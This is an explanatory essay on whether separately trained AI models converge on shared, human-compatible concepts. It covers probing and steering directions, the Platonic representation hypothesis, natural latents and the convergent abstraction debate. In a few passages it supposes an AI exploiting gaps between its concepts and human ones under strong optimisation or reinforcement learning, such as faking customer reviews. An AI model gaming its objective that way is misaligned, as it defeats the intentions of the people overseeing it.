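# Representational convergence across AI models as evidence for shared, human-compatible concepts

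## The argument from convergence and the ideas it uses

Representational convergence is the tendency of separately trained neural networks to represent the same inputs in increasingly similar ways. It interests AI alignment researchers, who try to get AI systems to pursue what humans want, because it may be a sign that humans and AI systems share some concepts. If they do, a designer could perhaps take a concept that people care about, find it inside an AI, and make it the AI's goal. Finding similar representations in similar networks is far from enough to establish this, and researchers disagree about how strongly the evidence supports it.

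Llama and Gemma are language models trained separately by Meta and Google. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) gave both models Yelp reviews, half positive and half negative, and recorded the numbers each model computed internally at the end of each review. For each model, they subtracted the average for the negative reviews from the average for the positive ones, which gave a direction from negative to positive sentiment. Llama's direction can't be used directly in Gemma because the two models use different internal coordinates. But Sadeghi and Becker also fitted a translation between the models on neutral text that contained no information about sentiment, and Llama's direction, once translated, pushes Gemma toward positive words too.

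### Reading a concept and adding it

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model holds a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, for every token. The vector a model assigns to an input is its *representation* of that input. A single number in the vector need not stand for anything. Much of the information lies in which inputs have vectors close together or far apart, and two models can be compared on this pattern even when their vectors use different coordinates. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) characterises a representation by this pattern of similarities among inputs, and counts two models as aligned when their patterns match.

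A *concept direction* is a direction in this space of vectors along which inputs differ in one concept, such as sentiment. Researchers can use it to detect the concept with a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes the model's vectors as input. They can also change what the model writes by *steering* it, which means adding the direction to its vectors while it runs. Neither probing nor steering changes the model's weights, the numbers set during training.

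For example, suppose a model's vectors have only two entries, the vectors for positive reviews average (4, 5), and those for negative reviews average (1, 1). The difference between these averages is (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing it by its length gives the direction w = (0.6, 0.8).

The probe scores a vector by multiplying it by w entry by entry and adding the products. The positive average scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4 and the negative average scores 1.4. The threshold is 3.9, halfway between them. A new review with the vector (2, 1) scores 2.0, which is below the threshold, so the probe classes it as negative.

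Steering adds a multiple of w. Five times w is (3, 4), which moves (2, 1) to (5, 5). The score is now 7.0, well on the positive side, and the later layers process (5, 5) as if the review had produced it. Subtracting a multiple of w would lower the score.

Because w has length 1, adding 5w to any vector raises its score by 5, but only an experiment can show whether this changes the text the model writes. If the later layers don't use this direction, the probe's sentiment score will change while the text stays as gloomy as before.

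The best direction for reading a concept may not be the best one for changing it, a further problem that Sadeghi and Becker put at the centre of their work. Suppose that the second entry also varies a great deal with the length of the review, so that within each class its variance is 16, while the first entry has a variance of 1 and the two vary independently. A good probe should then put little weight on the noisy second entry. The standard method, the Fisher discriminant, divides each entry of the difference by that entry's variance, which gives (3, 0.25), a direction almost entirely along the first entry. The two classes sit about 1.5 standard deviations apart along w and about 3.2 apart along the new direction. The better probe therefore depends very little on the entry in which the two classes differ most. It would be a mistake to assume that its direction is the one in which the model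 "moves" from negative to positive.

The distinction between probes and steering directions also matters when translating them from one model to another. The translation has the form h(Gemma) ≈ M·h(Llama) + b, where M is a matrix and b a constant vector. A steering direction is a difference between two vectors, so b cancels and translating the direction only requires multiplying it by M. A probe is a rule for scoring vectors. Using Llama's probe in Gemma requires a second map, fitted in the reverse direction, to translate Gemma's vector into Llama's coordinates, where the probe can score it. "The concept is in both models" can therefore mean that the same probe works in both after translation, or that the same steering direction does.

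A common way to get a direction is to subtract averages taken over labelled examples. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, use this method to steer a large model with a direction from a small one. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, instead compute, for each word, the direction at an inner layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. Subtracting the vector for "dog" from the vector for "elephant" then gives a direction from dog to elephant.

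### Why shared concepts would help

Sentiment and elephants are easy cases. Alignment needs concepts such as wellbeing or consent, and *The Pointers Problem* (2020), by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, explains why these are harder. People mostly care about things they infer from what they see and hear. A neighbour's happiness, for example, is a latent variable in a person's model of the world, meaning that it is inferred rather than observed. Yet the person wants the neighbour to be happy, not just to seem happy. The *pointers problem* is the problem of making an AI's goal refer to the things that such variables represent. In Wentworth's example, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. If one world contains a genocide that the pictures don't show, the person ranks it no lower than the rest. If the pictures include news broadcasts of mass graves, the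 person ranks that world low. The AI may learn from these rankings that people want genocides kept out of the news.

Wentworth thinks more pictures would not solve the problem, because an AI that tries to help must plan with either the human's model of the world or its own. The human's model contains errors that would make the AI predict badly, and the AI's own model may lack the variables that human values depend on. If humans and AIs shared concepts, the second problem would be much smaller. The AI's model would already contain something corresponding to "happy" or "tree", and the designer would have to find it and connect it to the goal, which looks much easier than defining happiness in terms of atoms. In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, Wentworth (2021) expected the benefit for alignment to be dramatic. *Convergence of abstractions*, part of a research agenda on the subject,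 sketches a plan to get a system whose world model represents human values accurately enough, then build a fairly simple optimiser around it that targets this representation. It also describes the plan as far from sufficient for building safe superintelligence.

Even if different minds shared the same concepts, some values would still not refer to anything real. Another of Wentworth's examples is a person who cares about the happiness of ghosts, which don't exist.

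### The five steps

With these ideas in hand, the argument from convergence runs as follows.

1. **Convergence.** Separately trained models come to represent the same inputs in similar ways.
2. **Cause.** They do so because the structure of the world favours certain concepts.
3. **Human fit.** Humans live in the same world, so the concepts that the models share are human concepts too.
4. **Use.** A designer can make such a concept the target of an AI's behaviour.
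5. **Persistence.** The concept stays in place, and stays human, as the AI becomes more capable.

Each step can fail even if all the earlier ones hold. If each step had an 80% chance of holding, given the steps before it, the whole argument would have about a 33% chance of holding.

Models might converge on some concepts, such as apples, but not on others, such as promises. Their measured overall similarity will also depend on whether one compares each item's nearest neighbours or the arrangement of all the items.

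Huh and colleagues separate the claim that models agree from the claim about why they agree. They borrow the name "Anna Karenina scenario" for the possibility that all well-performing networks represent the world alike. They speak of a "platonic representation" only where the common representation also reflects the reality behind the data. Ghosts show why the distinction is needed. Two models that learned from human writing could agree closely on what a ghost is, where ghosts appear and how they differ from vampires, and the writing would be the cause of their agreement.

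The argument also reasons from an effect, convergence, to one of its possible causes. If the world favours certain concepts, we should expect models to converge, so convergence is some evidence that it does. The strength of that evidence depends on how surprising convergence would be if the world did not favour those concepts. It would not be very surprising among models that learn by similar methods from overlapping collections of human text. This seems to be the weakest step in the argument as people usually give it, but better experiments could strengthen it by comparing models that have less in common.

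Even when models converge because of a real regularity in the world, the concept they share may not match the human one. Smiles are such a regularity, and representing them is useful to any model trained on photographs of people. Two models could share a concept that covers every contented smile but also the fixed grin of someone in pain. On ordinary photographs, it would look just like the human concept of happiness. A *human-compatible concept*, in the sense that alignment needs, has to sort cases as the human concept does, including the unusual cases that matter. Agreement between two models cannot show this by itself, because both may misclassify the same cases.

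Models might also acquire human concepts directly from human text, rather than by learning about the same world humans do. This could include concepts of things that don't exist, such as ghosts. Learning concepts from text could be good enough for a designer working with today's language models. But if a system goes on to learn mainly from its own trials, there is no obvious reason for it to keep the concepts it got from text.

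Even if a model has a concept that matches the human one in every case, the designer still has to use it. Steering a model toward positive sentiment makes it write like a satisfied customer, but does not give it the goal of satisfying customers, let alone the ability to tell a plan that satisfies them from one that fakes their reviews. For a concept to serve as a target, the system must choose its actions according to whether they bring about what the concept describes. Detecting the concept accurately with a probe, or steering the model with it effectively, does not meet that condition.

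Finally, persistence may fail. A more capable system might drop a concept for finer ones, much as physicians dropped the four humours. Or it might keep the concept but search so hard for ways to satisfy it that it reaches cases nobody checked. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, raises this second worry about moral concepts, suggesting that an AI's idea of goodness could match the human one across a very large range of cases and still diverge from it under strong optimisation.

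Each step can hold to a degree, and some concepts may pass more of the steps than others. "Tree" could plausibly pass all of them, but an AI whose concept of "consent" failed at human fit would still not be aligned.

### Three views of the inference

The first view is that the world determines which concepts AI models converge on. It includes the Platonic representation hypothesis, according to which neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. It also includes Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, according to which the world supports certain summaries that many kinds of mind, including human minds, will find and use. Supporters of this view defend the claim about cause. Wentworth also defends human fit, and if he is right about both, there is some reason to hope for persistence, because a more capable AI would still be studying the same world.

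*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* argues that convergence depends on shared training conditions, such as similar data, sensors and pressures on the learner. It accepts that models converge but denies that this shows the world to be the main cause. It also doubts that convergence will persist, because the training conditions may change.

The remaining view is that a concept shared across models is not yet a target. Its supporters can accept the argument up to the claim that shared concepts match human ones. They dispute that such a concept can be used as a target, and that any target would persist under heavy optimisation.

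These positions overlap. Someone can believe that agreement comes from shared training and also that a shared concept would make a poor target. Wentworth, a leading defender of the idea that the world determines the concepts, wrote in 2020 that the problem of pointing at them was the main conceptual barrier to alignment.

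## The view that the structure of the world fixes the concepts

Anyone who thinks the world determines which concepts models converge on needs to explain how. Huh and colleagues give reasons why training should push different networks toward one representation. They then show that, in a simplified world, a network learning from images and a network learning from text would arrive at the same pattern of similarities between inputs. Wentworth and David Lorell instead ask which variables must appear, in some form, in the model of anyone who predicts a given part of the world well. Their answer concerns individual variables, such as the temperature of a gas, not similarities between inputs.

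### Why training might narrow the options

A large network can fit its training data in many ways, so it is not obvious why two networks should fit it the same way. Huh and colleagues propose three pressures that would narrow the options.

One proposed cause of convergence is the number of tasks a network must perform. A network that only has to tell cats from dogs could rely on the shape of the ears. If it must also judge how far away the animal is, whether it is asleep and what it is standing on, fewer representations will work. Each training example and each objective adds a constraint. Cao and Yamins had earlier called this the contravariance principle, which says that harder goals have fewer solutions. Huh and colleagues count ordinary language modelling as many tasks, because predicting the next word of arbitrary text draws on many kinds of knowledge.

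Greater capacity could also make models converge. If one representation is best for a given objective, two large networks are more likely to find it than two small ones, even if the large networks have different architectures. The small networks may both be unable to express it and may settle on different approximations. This argument assumes that there is a single best representation. If several were equally good, size alone would not select one of them.

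Size also creates a problem, because a network with a billion parameters could represent dogs in a needlessly complicated way that a network with a million parameters could not. Huh and colleagues respond that deep networks are biased toward simple solutions, and they conjecture that this bias grows with size. Engineers often add explicit penalties for complexity, but the bias seems to exist even without them.

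All three pressures are plausible, but a supporter of the convergent abstraction hypothesis, which attributes convergence to shared training conditions, could accept them all. Training on more tasks will make two networks' representations more similar only if the tasks are related. What counts as simple for a network depends partly on its architecture and how it learns. Huh and colleagues link convergence to the world through the data. They argue that as a dataset grows, a network that fits it well should also fit the process that generated it.

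They restrict the argument to general-purpose systems. A program that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little in common, and a shortcut that ignores most of reality may be more efficient for a narrow job. They also mention that AI researchers often try to imitate human reasoning, which could make models human-like even if quite different kinds of intelligence are possible.

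### From co-occurrence to a shared pattern of similarities

Huh and colleagues offer, as one candidate among several, a mathematical account of what the networks would be converging on. They imagine a world that consists of a sequence of separate events. A camera turns each event into an image, and a writer turns each event into a piece of text. Both do so one-to-one, meaning that the same event always gives the same image and the same text, and different events always give different images and different texts.

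The network in this argument is a *contrastive learner*. It is trained on pairs of observations, some from nearby moments and some picked independently at random, and has to classify each pair as "nearby" or "random". It assigns a vector f(x) to each observation x and scores a pair by the inner product of the two vectors, the same multiply-and-add operation that a probe uses.

Suppose that dogs make up 10% of events and leashes 5%. If we pick two events at random, the chance that the first is a dog and the second a leash is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. Among pairs from nearby moments the chance is higher, say 0.02, because people walk their dogs on leashes. The *pointwise mutual information* (PMI) of the two is the logarithm of the ratio between these chances:

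PMI(dog, leash) = log₂ [0.02 / (0.1 × 0.05)] = log₂ 4 = 2.

PMI is positive for things that occur together more often than they would by chance, zero for unrelated things, and negative for things that tend not to occur together.

The best possible classifier needs exactly this number. If half of the training pairs are nearby ones, a dog-leash pair is four times as likely to be nearby as random, so the correct score, in log odds, is 2. A different mix of pairs would shift every score by the same constant. In one common training method the shift could at first depend on which observation comes first in the pair. But swapping a and b changes neither their inner product nor their PMI, so the shift has to be the same for all pairs. Training therefore pushes the network toward

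f(a) · f(b) = PMI(a, b) + c.

The last step uses the one-to-one assumption. If every dog gives one particular image and one particular piece of text, the image, the text and the dog all occur equally often, and so do their combinations with leashes. The ratio is 4 in all three cases. The image learner and the text learner then approach the same inner products, apart from their constants:

f_image(a) · f_image(b) − c_image = PMI(a, b) = f_text(a) · f_text(b) − c_text.

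Only the pattern of similarities has to match, not the vectors themselves.

The derivation requires vectors with the right scores, which might not exist because not every table of numbers is a table of inner products. Huh and colleagues call the conditions for their existence mild, but they prove that such vectors exist only when no two different events occur together more often than chance and all pairs of different events have similar PMI values. Dogs and leashes break the first requirement because they occur together more often than chance. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so suitable vectors may well exist in worlds that don't meet them, but the proof does not cover those worlds. The derivation also doesn't cover models such as Llama and Gemma, which learn by predicting the next token, though Huh and colleagues cite other work suggesting that models trained by prediction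 also learn co-occurrence.

The assumption that does the most work is the one-to-one assumption, and real captions violate it all the time. Suppose that half of the dogs are pets and half are strays. The photographs show the difference, but the writer puts "a dog" under both. Pets and strays each make up 5% of events. Among nearby pairs, the chance of a pet followed by a leash is 0.018 and the chance of a stray followed by a leash is 0.002, which add up to the 0.02 we had before. For the image learner,

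PMI(pet, leash) = log₂ [0.018 / 0.0025] ≈ 2.8,

PMI(stray, leash) = log₂ [0.002 / 0.0025] ≈ −0.3.

For the text learner, the PMI of "a dog" with a leash is still 2. The image learner should give pets a high score with leashes and strays a score slightly below zero, while the text learner has one vector for both animals. No change of coordinates will turn one pattern into the other. A larger text model won't help, because the captions don't distinguish pets from strays.

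Huh and colleagues acknowledge that images and text don't always carry the same information. A sentence can't convey everything about watching a total solar eclipse, and it is hard to see how a photograph could express a belief in freedom of speech. They suggest a weaker hypothesis for such cases, that two representations align only up to a limit set by the information the inputs share and the capacity of each model. As a preliminary test, they took images with very detailed descriptions and had a language model shorten the descriptions to various lengths. As the descriptions got longer, their representations in language models better matched the images' representations in vision models, as the weaker hypothesis predicts.

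That hypothesis seems much more believable than the original, but it also implies less. Two models would share whatever both of their inputs record. A photograph often doesn't show whether someone consented to something, so a vision model and a language model could represent dogs very similarly without this being evidence that they represent consent similarly.

### The colour study

Huh and colleagues also tested the idea on real data, using colours. Abdou and colleagues had already found that the distances between colour words in language models resemble the distances people perceive between the colours. Huh and colleagues tested whether the co-occurrence of colours in images would give the same arrangement.

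The researchers sampled 300,000 pairs of pixels from a collection of small photographs, with the two pixels in each pair at most four pixels apart. They counted how often each combination of colours occurred and computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of each pair of colours, without using a neural network. For text, they put 20 colour words into short sentences and recorded the vectors that two language models assigned to them. One model had been trained to fill in missing words and the other with a contrastive method.

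They placed the colours in a three-dimensional space so that the distances between them matched the dissimilarities in the data as closely as possible. They then rotated, shifted, rescaled and, where it helped, mirrored each layout to fit CIELAB, a colour space designed so that equal distances look like equal differences to people. The layouts from pixels and from text both roughly resembled the colours' layout in CIELAB.

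Counting which colours sit side by side in photographs recovers something like the human arrangement of colours, and so does learning from text. One likely reason is that most surfaces in the world shade gradually, so similar colours end up next to each other. But the study is small, and it compares pictures of the layouts instead of reporting how closely they fit. Rotating and rescaling the layouts also helps them look alike.

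We might also expect images and text to match on colour because cameras record three colour channels to suit the three kinds of colour receptor in human eyes, and the people who wrote the text had such eyes too. Bees see ultraviolet, so they would presumably group flowers by colour differently. The study is decent evidence that images and text can carry a common structure, but some of that structure may come from human vision.

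### Summaries that many minds would use

The captions that made the derivation fail still share with the photographs the information that there is a dog. The natural abstraction hypothesis concerns this kind of shared information and does not require every observation to record everything. Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims.

- **Abstractability.** For most physical systems, the information that matters far away from the system fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself.
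- **Convergence.** A wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries.
- **Human-compatibility.** These summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.

Wentworth thinks that in physical systems generally, a few quantities persist over time or carry over to other parts of the system, while chaos and noise wipe out the rest. For example, a gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but the rest of the gearbox responds only to its angle of rotation. If balls bounce around in a box without losing energy, small uncertainties about their positions soon grow until nobody can say where any ball is, but the number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box stay the same.

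Abstractability and convergence together support the claim about cause. Human-compatibility is the claim about human fit, and it doesn't follow from the other two.

Wentworth regards abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical claims. He considers convergence more mathematical, although experiments will probably be needed to find out which theorems are worth proving. In April 2021 he proposed to simulate realistic systems in low-level detail, compute which information reaches distant parts of the simulation, and check whether this information is compact and whether a person would recognise it. He would then train various predictors on the same simulations and look for the summaries inside them. The eventual goal was a tool that anyone could point at an environment to get a list of the abstractions in it. The obvious way to compute the summaries requires far too much computing power,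 so most of the work that followed was theory.

### Natural latents

The most developed piece of that theory is a theorem that Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove in *Natural Latents* about two idealised reasoners, Alice and Bob. Both predict two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and assign the same probability to every combination of values, but they may explain what they see with completely different latent variables. The theorem gives conditions under which Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers.

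The answer depends on two properties that a latent variable Λ can have.

- Λ *mediates* between X₁ and X₂ if, once we know Λ, learning X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- Λ is *redundant* over X₁ and X₂ if either of them alone is enough to determine it. In symbols, Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A *natural latent* has both properties. When a gas in a closed container has settled down, its temperature is approximately a natural latent over two well-separated regions. We can estimate the temperature accurately from the molecules in either region, and once we know it, we can learn practically nothing more about one region from the exact state of the other.

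*Natural Latents: The Concepts*, an essay on the same idea, has a more visual example. One person draws random green and purple lines and sends a friend a copy of the green lines only. The friend then adds random purple lines. The green lines are a natural latent over the two pictures because they are redundant (we can read them off either picture) and they mediate (once we know them, knowing the purple lines in one picture doesn't help us predict those in the other). The whole first picture also mediates, but we can't recover it from the second picture. A single green line is redundant, but it doesn't account for the other green lines that the pictures share. A natural latent therefore contains everything that the two parts share and nothing else.

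The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of X₁ and X₂, and that each of their latents mediates between X₁ and X₂. Alice can then guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is also redundant, which makes it a natural latent.

Bob's latent determines Alice's because hers is redundant, which means we can read it off either X₁ or X₂ alone. Suppose that for some value of Bob's latent, Alice's could still be either 0 or 1. Once we fix Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ vary independently, so sometimes X₁ would give 0 while X₂ gave 1. That can't happen, because both readings always equal Alice's latent.

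Redundancy is also necessary, because Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent. X₁ trivially mediates between X₁ and X₂, since once we know X₁, learning it again gives us no more information about X₂. So if Alice's latent is a function of every latent Bob might use, it must be a function of X₁ and, by the same reasoning, a function of X₂.

If Alice and Bob both use natural latents over the same X₁ and X₂, the two latents determine each other and differ only in their labels, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. The essay *Why Care About Natural Latents?* connects this to the pointers problem. If a human concept and a variable in a neural network are both natural latents over the same parts of the world, each can be translated into the other.

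Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version for latents that satisfy the conditions only approximately. This matters in practice because exact redundancy requires some quantity to be precisely equal in two parts of the world.

### Batches of flips and single flips

Alice has a coin that may be biased, and she initially thinks every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely. She flips it in two batches of 1,000. The bias mediates between the batches, because once she knows it, seeing one batch doesn't help her predict the other. The bias is also approximately redundant, because she can estimate it to within about 0.03 from either batch alone. Someone who saw 702 heads in one batch and someone who saw 695 in the other would estimate nearly the same bias.

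If she flips it only twice and treats each flip as a separate part of the world, the bias still mediates between the flips, but it is far from redundant. Someone who saw only a head would put the chance of heads at 2/3, and someone who saw only a tail would put it at 1/3. If the coin is fair, two people who each saw a different flip will disagree half of the time.

We can measure the difference by whether a batch contains more heads or more tails, a simpler quantity that Wentworth and Lorell use in their own calculation. Two batches of 1,000 flips have different majorities only about 2% of the time. Given one batch, the average uncertainty about the other's majority is 0.058 bits, where one bit would be complete ignorance. By the approximate version of the theorem, the bias must leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority, and so must any other latent that makes the batches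 independent. If each batch is a single flip, the majorities differ a third of the time and the uncertainty is 0.92 bits. The same formula then gives a limit of 1.84 bits, which guarantees nothing because the uncertainty can never exceed one bit.

Bob might have no notion of bias and think instead about how the metal is distributed within the coin and how Alice's thumb strikes it. If his variables account for all the dependence between the two batches, they still almost always determine which side comes up more often. If each batch were a single flip, he could use the first flip as his latent, and nobody could recover the bias from it.

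The majority is redundant, but it isn't a natural latent because the batches share information that it leaves out. Coins that land heads 55% and 95% of the time, for example, will both give a majority of heads. The bias rounded to the nearest tenth captures more of the shared information, but finer rounding makes the two batches give different answers more often. Being a natural latent is therefore a matter of degree even for a coin, and it would be surprising if everyday concepts fit the definition more closely.

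### Old concepts in new theories

Wentworth and Lorell also apply the theorem to scientific change, where a new theory replaces an old one that correctly predicted two parts of the world. If the new theory's latents explain all of the interaction between those parts, then any natural latent of the old theory is a function of the new theory's latents. They suggest this could help explain why general relativity has to reduce to Newtonian gravity in the appropriate limit.

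For instance, an engineer who had never heard of molecules could infer the temperature of a settled tank of gas from either half of the tank. A physicist who describes the same gas through the motion of its molecules uses very different variables. But if those variables explain why the two halves always give the same reading, the theorem implies that we can calculate the temperature from them, and we do so using the molecules' average kinetic energy. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the four humours can be calculated from another theory's variables, because the theory of humours did not predict illness correctly.

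This is probably the most encouraging result for anyone who hopes an AI's concepts will stay recognisable as it learns more. The theorem can hold even if the AI knows a great deal that people don't, because the two only have to agree about X₁ and X₂. But if the AI comes to predict X₁ and X₂ better than people do, the theorem's first assumption fails, and only the approximate version could apply.

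The old latent "survives" in the sense that it is a function of all the new latents taken together. The new theory may not have a separate variable for it, and people who use the new theory may never calculate it. A physicist could track every molecule in the tank and never think about temperature. A designer who wants to make temperature part of an AI's goal would still have to calculate it, or find a place in the AI where something like that calculation already happens.

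### Gaps in the theory

In *Natural Abstractions* (2023), Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan reviewed Wentworth's work two years before the natural latents paper came out. They think the direction is worth pursuing and find many of the claims plausible from intuition and examples. They don't think the theorems add much support. Some of their objections no longer apply, but the most important ones still do.

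Their main objection is that no theorem shows that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions. Wentworth's results describe the information that different parts of the world share, but they don't show that training or evolution produces minds that use it. *Natural Latents* doesn't show this either, since convergence was not its main subject, but it gives two reasons to expect convergence. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, so a system that can pass only a little information from one stage of its processing to the next might tend to keep it. It is also the largest redundant variable, so a system that has to cope with unreliable inputs might tend to track it. Both reasons seem sensible to me, but Wentworth and Lorell present them as intuitions and don't try to derive them for networks trained by gradient descent.

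Jenner and colleagues also ask whether natural abstractions form a discrete set. One system might track a gear's rotation speed and its temperature. Another might track only a weighted sum of the two, and since the weights could be anything, there is a continuous range of such systems. To call "speed" and "temperature" natural, we need a reason for minds to use them separately. The 2025 theorem doesn't give one, because it identifies a natural latent only up to relabelling, and the pair (speed + temperature, speed − temperature) contains the same information as the pair (speed, temperature).

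Another difficulty is that the definitions depend on how we divide the world into parts. In an example from Jenner and colleagues, two particles are either both to the left of some point or both to the right. If we describe the system by the two positions, the side is redundant, since either position reveals it. But a physicist could equally well use the particles' centre of mass and the distance between them. The distance does not reveal the side, so the side is no longer redundant.

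Wentworth replied that physical influence is local, which gives a strongly preferred way of dividing the world into patches of space and time, and that descriptions mixing several distant patches don't make sense. Jenner was not convinced, because he thought it perfectly reasonable to describe many particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it. He also pointed out that a series of overlapping local changes of description can add up to a non-local one. *Natural Latents* assumes that Alice and Bob can agree on a division, so it doesn't settle the dispute. Locality seems a good answer for gears and gases, but it's less clear what it implies for a person who sees and hears and an AI that receives text.

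The theorem's most important gap, for finding concepts inside AI systems, is that it doesn't constrain the form in which a system stores its information. Some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and cryptography relies on them. If an AI held a scrambled version of a human concept, the concept would still be a function of the AI's variables, and every condition of the theorem could hold, yet nobody could compute that function in practice. Wentworth entirely agreed with this criticism. It also applies to the 2025 theorem, which guarantees that a function exists without limiting how complicated it is, whereas a probe or a steering direction requires a very simple function. Huh and colleagues' derivation constrains the geometry of a representation but doesn't pick out any particular concept. So neither the theorems nor the derivation predicts that a given human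 concept will be a direction in a model's activation space.

The newer work has made progress on other points. Several of the early theorems held only in the limit of infinite distance. Jenner and colleagues objected that the abstractions people care about matter at finite distances. The speed of a gear, for example, matters to someone standing next to it but not to anyone in another galaxy. Wentworth accepted this and later said that the finite case had turned out harder than he expected. *Natural Latents* deals with finite systems and gives explicit bounds on the errors. Wentworth also withdrew his earlier statement that abstractability was "basically proven", after Jenner and colleagues pointed out that no theorem showed the summaries to be small, which is what abstractability means.

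By 2023, two years after Wentworth announced the project to test the hypothesis, Jenner and colleagues still knew of no major test. Wentworth answered that he had run some simple checks on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. He added that where his theory was unsettled, it was also hard to tell whether an experiment measured the right thing. That is a fair reason for delay, but it means support for the hypothesis has to come mostly from experiments other people designed for other purposes.

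Human-compatibility has the least theory behind it. Wentworth and Lorell's best evidence for it is that small children learn a new word from a handful of examples. So few examples can't rule out enough of the possible meanings, so the child must have a short list of candidates before hearing the word. This is good evidence that people share concepts, but weaker evidence that an AI would have the same short list, because people also share a brain design and a way of life. No result shows that the words we care about denote natural latents, and Wentworth and Lorell leave open which words do. "Temperature" is a good candidate, because many parts of a gas each give independent, accurate evidence of it. A neighbour's happiness may be more like the bias of a coin that we have seen land once or twice. We have only an occasional smile or cheerful remark to go on, so different observers could reasonably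 form different ideas of it.

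## The view that convergence depends on shared data, sensors and training

Like the children in Wentworth and Lorell's argument, AI models that agree on a concept have more in common than the world they learn about. People also build the models in similar ways and for similar jobs. Convergence may depend on these shared conditions, in which case a learner without them would never form the concept.

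Jan Kulveit, a researcher at Charles University in Prague, defended this view in May 2026 in *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*. He took the idea from biology. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs have very different ancestors but look alike because they all had to move quickly and efficiently through water. Biologists call this convergent evolution. The shape they share also depends on having a spine, which evolved only once. Squid and octopuses hunt in the same water but have no spine, and their bodies are very different.

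Kulveit thinks concepts work in much the same way. Learners converge on a concept when they have similar data, pressures and goals, and few good solutions to choose from. The convergence can be real and reliable under those conditions but disappear when one of them changes.

### Conditions that all learners share, and local ones

Some of the pressures apply to every physical learner, because computation uses energy and energy supplies are limited. All learners therefore gain from compressing what they know. Describing an apple atom by atom takes about 10²⁵ numbers, but a learner that treats it as a single object often needs only a few, such as its position and momentum. Arithmetic also saves effort, because someone who knows that 3 + 2 = 5 doesn't have to learn it separately for sheep and for coins. Kulveit expects basic concepts like "object" to appear in animal brains, in vision models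 and even in programs that compress video.

All learners are also subject to the same physics, in which objects persist and causes have effects. Only some learners share other conditions. Human concepts centre on things at the scale of metres, seconds and kilograms. An animal that finds its way by sonar or smell will form different concepts from one that relies on sight. Language models are all trained on human writing. Architecture matters as well. Kulveit's main example is a kind of image classifier whose concepts come much closer to human ones when it has to give consistent answers at several resolutions. Some concepts may also depend on simpler ones the learner acquired earlier.

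He illustrates this with aliens who land on Earth. He would expect any aliens to know arithmetic, geometry, objects and causes. Aliens about our size that acted in similar surroundings would probably also have concepts like liquids, containers, tools and markets. If the aliens studied Earth or learned from human data, he would expect them to share more of our concepts, such as chairs, money, smiles and promises. The concepts that alignment needs seem to belong to this last group. For example, it is hard to see how a learner could arrive at "consent" from only physics and limited memory.

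### What agreement among similar learners can show

Kulveit thinks agreement between similar learners is weak evidence about the world, because they would probably agree whether or not the world favoured their concepts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two similar models have a 95% chance of sharing a concept if the world favours it, and a 90% chance if only their shared training does. Someone who starts with even odds between these explanations and then finds that the models agree should raise the probability of the first to about 51%. If the models instead differed in data, sensors and architecture, so that the chances were 80% and 20%, agreement should raise it to 80%.

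Kulveit thinks the results on natural latents identify one important source of convergence. Natural latents are variables that account for everything two parts of the world share. In those cases, the stable summary comes from the world itself. The results don't determine which concepts a given learner will use, or whether those concepts would survive a change in its architecture, objective or optimisation pressure. Concepts that survived all of those changes would presumably be good evidence against his view.

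Whether convergence is general or depends on particular conditions matters to Kulveit mainly because of goodness. Some people believe that Claude Opus 3, Anthropic's language model, acquired a general and perhaps natural concept of good. If it did, handing important decisions over to AIs is more likely to go well. Refusing could even be risky, because people might retrain the models away from goodness and toward narrower goals. But if the concept converges only under particular conditions, Opus 3 could be genuinely good and still be dangerous to build on. Kulveit would then worry about further reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results and so pushes it to exploit any gap between its concept and ours. He says he doesn't know which is true. In both cases, training on human data produces models that seem to understand goodness, so we can't tell the two apart from the models' good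 behaviour so far.

Readers of the essay disagreed about how specific to humans the concept of "good" is. One argued that moral instincts evolved in intelligent primates that cooperate in large groups of mostly unrelated members, so human cultures would converge on "good" but intelligent insects that live in colonies might not. Another replied that instincts determine what motivates us, whereas concepts determine how we sort things. People have the concepts of complete egoism and complete altruism, though they are neither complete egoists nor complete altruists. This seems right, and it means that an AI could have our concept of goodness without being motivated by it.

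### Are these really two hypotheses?

A commenter who defends natural abstractions complained that Kulveit had not explained how features of the world differ from concepts on which similar learners converge. In this commenter's version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, learners need to share only the pressures to predict well and to use little time and memory, which practically every learner faces. Saying that the world favours a concept is then nearly equivalent to saying that learners under these pressures will find it. Another reader made the same point using the example of wings, which evolved several times because the laws of physics limit the ways to fly.

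The wings show that the world and the pressures on a learner can both explain convergence. But the two hypotheses still differ about any concept that requires pressures beyond the two basic ones, such as a social life or a particular kind of eye. The commenter accepts this, and says the natural abstraction hypothesis would no longer be strong enough to be interesting if agents had to share more than those two. The disagreement is therefore about how much two learners must have in common before they share a given concept, which could be very little for "object" and a lot for "promise".

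The same commenter guesses that "good", as humans understand it, is not a natural abstraction. So this defender of natural abstractions holds a view close to Kulveit's on the concept that matters most for alignment.

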